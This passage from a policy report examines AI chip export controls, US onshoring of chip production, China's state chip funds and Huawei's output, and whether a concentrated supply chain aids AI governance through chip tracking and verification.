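The United States appears in every row of both columns. Its power over Korean HBM comes partly from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which put some HBM under export controls. Taiwan loses its say over packaging and shipping, and most of its say over the logic dies. South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Malaysia have the same say as before.

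The Arizona column describes the future. Until Arizona has its own packaging plants, Taiwan could still stop most of the finished chips from leaving.

Companies usually ship AI chips inside servers, so the country where they assemble the servers also has some control over the chips. Mexico, for example, would have some control over the chips in servers built there, whether the chips were made in Taiwan or Arizona.

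The sale to Malaysia needs a US licence by either route. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS thinks buyers in these countries are unusually likely to pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required companies to get a permit before sending American AI chips out of the country.

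### What Taiwan and South Korea can still refuse

Taiwan has its own export controls. It keeps a list of strategic high-tech goods and a list of foreign organisations that need special approval to receive them. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the second list in June 2025. These controls have mostly aligned with American ones, so the US government has had little reason to fear a Taiwanese refusal.

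Taiwan has tried using chips as leverage for its own purposes at least once. In September 2025, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days. This suggests that Taiwan is willing to threaten such limits but careful about imposing them. A similar threat against the United States would be much riskier because Taiwan depends heavily on American weapons.

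A second set of rules covers technology. Taiwan's National Security Act makes it a crime to illegally take "core key technologies" out of the country, including processes of 14 nm and below. The government can also block large investments abroad on security grounds. It approved TSMC's $20 billion transfer to Arizona under this power in July 2026. Together with the unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its best technology in Taiwan first, these powers give Taiwan a lot of influence over what the Arizona fabs can make.

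That influence works slowly. Taiwan could delay a new process or keep engineers at home, but it could not quickly stop an Arizona fab from making chips on a process the fab already had. It could stop a shipment from Taiwan the same day by refusing an export permit. Onshoring therefore removes Taiwan's fastest means of control but leaves the slower ones.

South Korea gives up very little by comparison. American plants will need Korean HBM for years, and the Korean government can also restrict exports of advanced memory technology that it has designated a "national core technology". If Micron makes much more HBM in the 2030s, South Korea's position will weaken, whether the plants are in Idaho, Japan or Singapore.

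Onshoring takes some leverage over logic chips away from Taiwan, but only over the production that moves, which will probably still be a small share in 2030. The usual claim that onshoring shifts leverage from Taiwan and South Korea to the United States is therefore about half right.

### What a factory in America adds

The most important power a government gains from making chips at home may be the power to direct production. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act since 1950 to put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. A president could use the law to make a fab in Arizona fill government orders first, but could only ask Taiwan to do the same with fabs there. Export controls don't provide this power, because blocking a sale to one buyer doesn't require the factory to supply another.

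Inspection would be easier too. American investigators can demand a domestic company's records and search its premises with a warrant. Abroad, they usually need the host government's help. Officials with access to production records could count AI chips at the factory and follow them from there, which would be a good start for any compute-tracking system.

In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's AI processors. US rules already forbade TSMC to make such dies for Huawei without a licence, but the order came from another company and nobody at TSMC stopped it. An American inspector with full access to the same order book might also have missed it without knowing what to look for in the design.

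BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. Fabs and packaging companies can overcome this presumption in certain ways, but the November 2026 rule removed some of those ways for designers based in countries where AI chips need a licence.

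This change is likely to hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging companies, because they used a fast track through approved packagers for orders from other countries, according to 이형두 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies. BIS can therefore decide which checks a Korean factory makes on its customers, even when no American plant is involved.

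### Why China-bound H200 chips went through America

US export rules already govern sales to China of chips made in Taiwan, such as Nvidia's H200. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some chip sales to China that BIS would previously have refused by default. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, while Nvidia's Rubin is far over them.

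The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. A shipment directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first. There, an independent, US-headquartered laboratory must check samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states.

The detour also makes the chips count as imports, so the 25% duty of January 2026 applies. A direct tax on the sale to China would have been legally difficult because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

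Onshoring would undo this arrangement. If TSMC made and packaged the H200 in Arizona, Nvidia could have it tested and exported without importing it. The government could still refuse the export licence, but it could not collect the import duty.

BIS also attached conditions about supply. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that no foundry capacity anywhere in the world will move from chips for American users to the chips for China. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number that American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could export at most half a million. As American buyers move to newer chips, that ceiling will stop rising.

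So a US licence can influence how TSMC divides its capacity in Taiwan. But the ban on diverting capacity mentions foundries and not memory, although HBM has been at least as scarce as logic chips. A memory shortage would still matter under the first condition if it delayed American orders.

In March 2026 Nvidia shifted capacity from the H200 to newer chips. The licence conditions were meant to encourage this, but Nvidia might have done it without them. It had more orders for its newer chips than it could fill, and it could not be sure how many H200s China would let its companies buy.

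### Controlling who uses a chip

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid most of these controls by renting chips instead of buying them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a Chinese AI developer.

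The November rule requires a licence when the seller knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of compute to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It applies "wherever located" and wherever TSMC made the chips. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, added up over all the chips involved:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200 chips

A Rubin chip scores 200,000 at Nvidia's peak figure for 4-bit arithmetic, so 60 of them, less than one 72-chip rack, would reach the threshold. Reaching it with H200s would take about 95 servers, drawing roughly one megawatt before cooling. A site that small would be much harder to spot from its power use than the 25-megawatt cluster in Sastry and colleagues' example.

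The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for its own use and later rents them to a Chinese company. The owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Owners and operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Sellers can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a little American content. The rule doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on social media.

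BIS (2026) describes the change as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments, though the two are still not quite the same. BIS will consider licences for rented compute case by case, but by default it will refuse them for chips going to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad. In guidance on 31 May, BIS reminded exporters that such sales need a licence wherever the buyer is located. Quartz (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023 and reports that it was unclear whether Chinese companies had been getting chips through operations in places like Malaysia.

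The January policy makes this even odder, because a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s it wants in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for H200s it wants in Kuala Lumpur.

Developers can probably get around the new rule. BIS adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work and data as one system, but not those in separate ones. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected companies and stay below the threshold at each. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but much less so for running many copies of a finished model.

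Data centres must also identify their customers and those customers' indirect owners. BIS will have to rely largely on the data centres' honesty and on foreign governments. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. That threat probably gives BIS more influence in Malaysia than a fab in Arizona would, because BIS can't tell from factory records who is logging in to a server overseas.

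Onshoring might even leave a gap, because the rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip made in Arizona and installed in Texas involves none of these, so the rule does not seem to stop an American data centre from renting it to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the courts may have to decide how far such controls reach.

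### What subsidy contracts could require

A subsidy gives a government another way to set terms, because a company that wants the money has to sign a contract. CHIPS Act recipients cannot significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the grant if they do. A similar limit applies to companies that claim the tax credit. Commerce also required companies seeking more than $150 million to explain how they would provide childcare for their workers.

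Commerce could in principle ask for conditions that help with AI oversight:

- regular reports of how many AI dies a fab makes, and for which designers
- access for inspectors without a court order
- checks on customers that go beyond what export rules require
- a promise to fill certain government orders first in an emergency

The first looks most useful. It would give officials a count of chips where they are made, and it would be a small burden on a manufacturer, which already keeps these records. But it would be of limited use while most AI chips come from plants in Taiwan, unless the contract covered the company's entire output. TSMC might well refuse such a term because its grant is small relative to its revenue.

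Location verification is a more ambitious idea. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some means of confirming where they are. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time before the answer arrives sets a limit on the distance:

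greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, so it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. The maximum distance is usually shorter in practice, because signals travel more slowly through cables than light does in a vacuum, and the chip needs time to reply. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the chip's key and answers from a machine nearer the server.

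This would help against smuggling but not against remote access. A chip that a Malaysian company rents to a Chinese developer stays in Malaysia and passes every check.

Subsidy contracts are also poorly suited to requiring location verification, because Nvidia decides what goes into its chips, while the factory grants go to TSMC, Intel and other manufacturers. The Commerce Department could forbid subsidised fabs to make AI chips without the feature, but designers might then order those chips from Taiwan. An export rule would cover chips made in either the US or Taiwan. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software to estimate where its chips are, so designers can add some location verification without a subsidy.

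Commerce does not appear to have used any published award for AI oversight. The closest examples are in the H200 licences. Applicants must list the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. They must also confirm that, unless BIS agrees, cloud providers will not give the weights of models trained on the chips to users not named in the application. BIS obtained these terms in return for permission to sell the chips, without subsidising a factory.

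Adding such terms to the existing factory awards is getting harder. Commerce has already paid out much of the money, including all of Intel's award. Companies still waiting for payments have signed contracts, so they would have to agree to any new conditions. The tariff relief in the Taiwan deal might be a better place to add them, because it could be worth more to TSMC and the government has not yet settled all the details.

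## How have China's state chip funds answered export controls?

American controls apply to AI chips made almost anywhere, but they can't stop China from making its own. China's government has funded a domestic chip industry since 2014, eight years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The industry has grown a lot, but Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will probably produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

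### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. It has raised money in three phases. The sizes below come from China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, and most of the targets come from TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

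| Phase | Start | Size | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | the contract chipmaker SMIC, the flash memory maker YMTC, packaging companies |
| II | 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan | SMIC, the DRAM maker CXMT, equipment and materials suppliers |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | equipment, materials, advanced packaging, AI chips |

China's state chip funds total 687 billion yuan, or about $100 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. The third phase, backed by the finance ministry and state banks, was worth $47.5 billion at its launch (Lim, 2024, *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*). Six large state banks promised a combined 114 billion yuan, a third of the phase, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

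China's Big Fund has raised an average of about $8 billion a year since 2014. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that China spends the equivalent of a US CHIPS Act on chipmaking every year. The CHIPS Act provided $50 billion for factories and research, so the claim could be right only if China's other channels add about $40 billion a year.

The third phase puts less money into ordinary fabs, and TrendForce describes separate investment arms for packaging, equipment and AI chips. The equipment arm has been the busiest, and put 450 million yuan into a company that develops machines for bonding HBM dies. The packaging arm had disclosed only two deals by August 2026, one a 300 million yuan stake in a company whose core assets are image-processing designs for cars. These two investments total about 0.2% of the phase's capital, so most of the money is either unspent or in less publicized deals.

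### Money from elsewhere

The Big Fund is only one part of Chinese industrial policy, in which RAND, an American research organisation, counts 18 instruments. Local governments also have their own funds. Four funds in Shanghai plan to invest 1.4 billion yuan and have found 41 possible projects in fields such as memory, AI chips and advanced packaging, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026).

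State-owned companies are also setting up chip funds. The insurer China Life is setting up one worth $737 million (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). In June, a group of chip companies launched a $577 million fund (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). State banks also lend directly to chipmakers. Since 2020, companies that make chips at 28 nm or below have been eligible for an exemption from corporate income tax for up to ten years.

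The government also steers chipmakers towards Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, with exceptions for advanced lines that still need foreign tools. This helps the equipment makers improve, because new tools get better mostly through use in working fabs. The requirement may also reduce yields at the fabs that have to use these tools.

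### Losses and corruption cases

The most notorious failure was a local project, Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC) in Wuhan. It planned to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced fabs, but ran out of money in 2020 and closed without making chips in volume. The Big Fund also has weak investments. It held 5.73% of Anlogic, a chip designer that expected to lose between 230 million and 280 million yuan in 2025.

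Corruption investigations since July 2022 have removed several of the fund's executives. China Policy reports that Lu Jun, a former president, and Ding Wenwu, a former general manager, were still awaiting trial in 2026. Investors expect the fund to invest more cautiously in its third phase as a result, which might explain that phase's slow start in packaging. This caution is a problem because the technologies China most needs are also the riskiest to fund.

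Since February 2026 the fund has sold, or announced plans to sell, more of its older holdings, including part of its stake in Anlogic. It is probably just selling companies that no longer need its support or that it no longer wants. The Chinese business magazine Caixin interprets the sales as a sign that a decade of subsidies is ending, but that seems premature. In June the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*), and in September the government published a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that prioritizes breakthroughs across the whole chip supply chain (People's Daily Online, 2026, *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*).

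### What began before October 2022

Much of this effort predates the October 2022 controls, including the first two phases, the tax exemption and both of China's main memory makers. China had also already set targets of meeting 40% of its chip needs at home by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. China missed the 2020 target by a wide margin.

Earlier American restrictions, such as Huawei's addition to the US trade blacklist in 2019, may have influenced the second phase. The first phase can't have been a response to any of these restrictions.

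The third phase is 69% larger than the second, but the second was 47% larger than the first. Another 47% increase would have produced a fund of about 300 billion yuan, so on this very crude comparison the controls account for at most 44 billion of the 344 billion. The fund's shift toward packaging, equipment and AI chips is better evidence of the controls' influence, because these are areas where Chinese companies have lost access to foreign suppliers or might lose it next.

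### What SMIC can make

SMIC's most advanced process in volume production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing a single layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors.

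Estimates of how well N+3 suits AI chips seem to conflict. The research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that yields would be too low for large data-centre chips. Epoch AI nevertheless expects Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, to use N+3. Huawei has made this easier by shrinking the dies, from two of about 665 square millimetres each in the older Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the 950.

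Die size matters because one defect can ruin a die. In the simplest model, if D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die:

share of working dies = e^(−D × A)

If a process had 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a rate invented for illustration, 70% of phone chips measuring 120 square millimetres would work, compared with 30% of the 950's dies and only 14% of the 910C's. A process can therefore be good enough for phones but very wasteful for AI chips. SMIC does not publish its yields, so the true figures may be quite different.

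Huawei should still be able to get enough logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) conservatively forecasts that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000 of those in the report's baseline scenario. Smaller designers may not get enough. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, reportedly wanted to triple its output in 2026, but TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for SMIC's capacity could prevent this.

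Lithography limits how far SMIC can improve its process. Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will remain at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least the end of the decade. Chinese researchers have outlined a way to get below 3 nm with DUV machines, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026), but turning that outline into a process that produces chips at a reasonable cost would take much more work.

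Packaging will matter more for Huawei's future AI chips. Huawei says its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects the new process to be only 20% denser. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Each failed package would waste more good silicon and memory, so Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging companies with little experience of chips this large.

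### Why HBM is the tightest limit

CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by capacity, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that CXMT could end 2026 making about 350,000 wafers a month, only 25,000 fewer than Micron (*CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*). The second phase of the Big Fund owns about 8.7% of CXMT, which is probably the state funds' greatest success in any part of the AI supply chain.

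CXMT still makes very little HBM. SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT would produce 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. If each stack has eight DRAM dies, the total is 16 million dies. Even at 200 good dies per wafer, CXMT would need 80,000 wafers, or about a week of production at the rate forecast for the end of 2026.

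CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity, but HBM needs a better process than the older products it mainly makes, and the dies then have to survive stacking. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* forecasts that Chinese companies will make HBM3 in volume by about 2027, but warns that bonding problems and low packaging yields could limit supply. HBM3 is already well behind the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin. If CXMT solves its process and packaging problems, it could convert existing capacity to HBM and increase output quickly.

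For now, Huawei gets around the shortage by using whatever memory it can find. Epoch AI estimates its 2026 production as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | probably low-power DRAM or something similar | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and another Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

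Half of these 1.5 million chips have no HBM, and another third have foreign HBM. Only about one in six uses Chinese HBM.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Other estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from 600,000 to 2 million chips. The low figure, in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, covers only the 910C. The high figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which uses deliberately generous assumptions.

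Huawei's revenue forecast also gives some reason to doubt the figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That would be $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. The other models may be much cheaper, Huawei may sell fewer than 1.5 million chips, or the forecast may leave out later orders.

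The comparison with Nvidia doesn't depend much on which estimate is right. Epoch AI converts each company's chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates 4%, using its figure of 2 million chips, and expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei's output would be an even smaller share of all US-designed compute, since Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips.

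These figures measure peak calculating speed and leave out memory speed, where Huawei does better. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a 950DT offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. But Huawei's software is less mature, so customers probably get less of the advertised performance.

### What the December 2024 HBM controls did

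In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, including HBM from South Korea. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China just before the restrictions. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 875,000 of these chips, more than the 800,000 chips Huawei made in 2025. Some of those stacks may have gone to other companies, but SemiAnalysis estimated that the total stockpile could support about 1.6 million 910Cs.

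The controls therefore had little effect on Huawei's output at first. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using up the last of it in 2026.

Export controls also seem to have changed Huawei's designs. The 950PR has half the memory speed of the older 910C, and Huawei sells it for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, which needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. This is a sensible way to use scarce HBM, but Huawei probably wouldn't have halved the memory speed if it had been free to choose any memory.

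Without the controls, Huawei would still have had to compete for HBM during a worldwide shortage, though it might have outbid Nvidia for some stacks.

Epoch AI's projections show what happens if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Its share of Nvidia's output depends on how much more HBM Nvidia has, and how much more compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte:

Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's = 1 ÷ (HBM gap × gap in compute per gigabyte)

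| Year | HBM gap | Gap in compute per gigabyte | Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | almost 3 | about 0.5% |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | about 1% |

China closes most of the gap in memory but gains only half a percentage point on Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. From about 2028, the weakness of Huawei's chips matters more than the supply of HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

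### Did the controls speed China up?

Many critics think export controls defeat their own purpose. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls bought time but pushed Chinese companies to build an industry free of Western influence. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that performance gaps caused by export controls last long.

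*A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) shows how export controls could fail. When a government cuts a rival off from a chokepoint input, less productive firms enter the market to fill the gap, and the sanction fails unless nearly all the old and new firms cooperate with it. The model fits tools and materials that a new company can learn to make in a few years, but it fits EUV lithography poorly, because no new supplier has appeared despite years of demand from China.

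Yoon and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study how strict export controls should be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports their finding that very strict controls can backfire by accelerating the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival keep evading them. They conclude that the best controls are in between, with carefully chosen enforcement and compliance costs that companies can bear.

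The result that stricter controls backfire holds only if the rival tries harder when controls tighten and the extra effort outweighs the loss of foreign tools and parts. If China would have spent the same amount anyway, stricter controls only reduce its access to those tools and parts.

The size of the Big Fund gives a rough idea of how much extra spending the controls might have prompted. Suppose progress equals spending multiplied by what each yuan achieves. If the controls caused the third phase's entire 69% increase, they would still slow China down if they reduced what each yuan achieves by more than 41%. If they caused only the 44 billion yuan above the earlier trend, the threshold would be about 13%. Losing EUV machines, the best American tools and foreign HBM could plausibly reduce what each yuan achieves by more than that.

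Besides subsidies, Chinese chipmakers are benefiting from stronger domestic demand. Nvidia's sales in China have collapsed, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent now order from Huawei. The $12 billion that Huawei expects in 2026 equals almost a quarter of the state fund's third phase, and sales recur every year. Customers also find faults and adapt their software, which an investment fund can't do. Some of this demand comes from Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips, so American controls are only partly responsible for it.

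Blocking Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while blocking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits what Huawei can supply to them. The critics are therefore most persuasive about controls on finished chips, and the case for controls on equipment and HBM is strong so far. Huawei's 910C used logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, so much of the company's apparent progress before 2026 depended on foreign factories.

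The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI compute by several years and strengthened China's determination to replace foreign suppliers. Both can be true because China was already committed to replacing them. The clearest sign that the critics were right would be a Chinese company producing good HBM or advanced lithography machines much earlier than forecast above.

### How long foreign leverage may last

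The leverage from export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably fade first. If the controls are speeding China up, CXMT could remove most of that leverage by about 2028, given how many DRAM wafers it has available. Leverage over lithography would last longer. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, Chinese fabs and better methods of training across scattered chips erode the leverage from concentrated chipmaking by about 2032.

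If the controls are mainly slowing China down, the leverage could last until about 2036, the end date in Ansari's optimistic scenario. Like his other date, this is a boundary for planning rather than a precise forecast. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

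Foreign governments' leverage will also weaken gradually. A country that makes 5% as much compute as its rival can still train dangerous models, and it depends less on foreign chips as its own output grows. By the early 2030s, foreign governments might still be able to keep China behind in total compute but no longer be able to control whether it has enough for a particular project.

Which of the two readings is right matters a great deal if AI can't replace the best human researchers until 2035, but little if it can in 2027 or 2028, because foreign suppliers would still have a large lead then under either reading.

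## Does a more resilient supply chain make AI harder to govern?

Foreign governments have leverage over Chinese AI companies because so few firms can make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them. The same scarcity would help any future attempt to track or limit AI chips worldwide. But a supply chain with few producers is fragile, and the usual remedy is many independent producers in different places. A policy that protects AI companies against a blockade of Taiwan might therefore also make AI harder to control.

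Making the chip supply chain more resilient does conflict with governing AI, but extra plants in allied countries cause little of the conflict because inspectors can cope with more sites. Inspectors would have much more trouble with a country that makes its own chips with its own chipmaking equipment and won't let them in.

### The case for staying concentrated

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest argument for concentration. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. He examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. His plan would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Officials would also track new chips from the factory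 to ensure that only those data centres received them.

Because so few plants make AI chips, Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records.

Rapid growth makes tracking at the factory more useful than it may sound. Suppose the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and owners retire no chips. After t years of monitoring, the share of compute that has come from a monitored factory is:

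share tracked = 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

That gives 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. The old chips would still exist, though. Nvidia's 2026 output alone has the computing power of about 23 million H100s, and Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train. Someone who hid 1% of that output would have enough for two 100,000-processor training runs at once.

Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and thinks losing it would be hard to reverse. He wants governments to use export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to more countries. At a minimum, he says, they should allow the equipment only into places likely to accept a future verification regime.

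*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built on similar ideas, would have inspectors track AI chips from the production of their logic dies and HBM to their installation in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other fairly freely, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. The treaty is stricter about equipment because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can supply new ones for many. Without this restriction, a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

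According to the draft, TSMC made most AI chips on its 5 nm family of processes, probably in only two or three plants. That count is already out of date, since Nvidia's Rubin uses 3 nm and TSMC is starting 2 nm production at several fabs, according to *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026). But all of these plants belong to TSMC.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge makes a similar case by comparing chips with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a set of countries that control their exports of sensitive nuclear goods. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the dual-use goods it covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Those few companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South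 Korea. Belfield therefore thinks a non-proliferation agreement for AI chips would need only a small group to participate actively. Its members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any country that did not meet international standards for regulating AI. A stockpile would not protect such a country for long, because chips go out of date quickly.

Ansari points out that detectors can find nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive. Chips give off no such signal, so AI governance may need a concentrated supply chain more than nuclear governance does.

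Ansari argues that all hardware-level governance depends on a concentrated supply chain, and that time is short. One proposal is to build meters into AI chips that count their calculations. Governments could require these meters fairly easily while a few companies make nearly all the chips. But developing the meters would take between 18 months and four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years. (By the formula above, four years of new chips would make up about 97% of the world's compute.) Ansari estimates that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more in total.

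If work began in early 2027, it would finish between 2033 and 2035 at best. That is too late for Ansari's pessimistic scenario, in which this leverage has eroded by about 2032, and only just in time for the optimistic one, which runs to 2036.

### The case against

Concentration gives a lot of power to whoever controls the supply, and they may not use it to make AI safer. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who found that a government with authority over the central points of a network can cut others off and gather information about them. Companies have some of this power too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that they can exercise it by choosing which customers get scarce capacity.

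Ansari warns that established AI companies could capture the regulator, that officials could suppress academic and open-source research, and that authoritarian governments could abuse the controls. Countries that import chips would also resist giving a foreign government the ability to switch those chips off. Some researchers have proposed requiring several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

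In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball objects to the chip-level controls themselves. He argues that a monitoring device in every AI chip would be a security hole required by law, and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing. Ansari raises the related danger that a hostile state could compromise a whole production run by inserting a backdoor at a foundry. When one company makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, one such attack could affect a large share of them.

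These are good reasons to limit what governments may do with their control over chips, but building more factories would not do much to prevent abuse. Five allied governments acting together can cut off a country as effectively as a single government can. Abuse is harder now partly because different countries control different stages of production. The Netherlands could stop selling EUV machines, for example, and South Korea could withhold HBM. If the United States brought every stage home, fewer governments would be able to refuse it, even though the world would have more plants.

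Concentration also makes oversight depend on peace in Taiwan. In the earlier example of a year without Taiwan, only 5% of normal AI chip output remains. Huawei makes about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in a normal year, so if it kept producing, it would make nearly as much compute as Nvidia. The United States would then have few new chips to withhold through export controls. Other countries would rush to build fabs and might not wait for inspectors.

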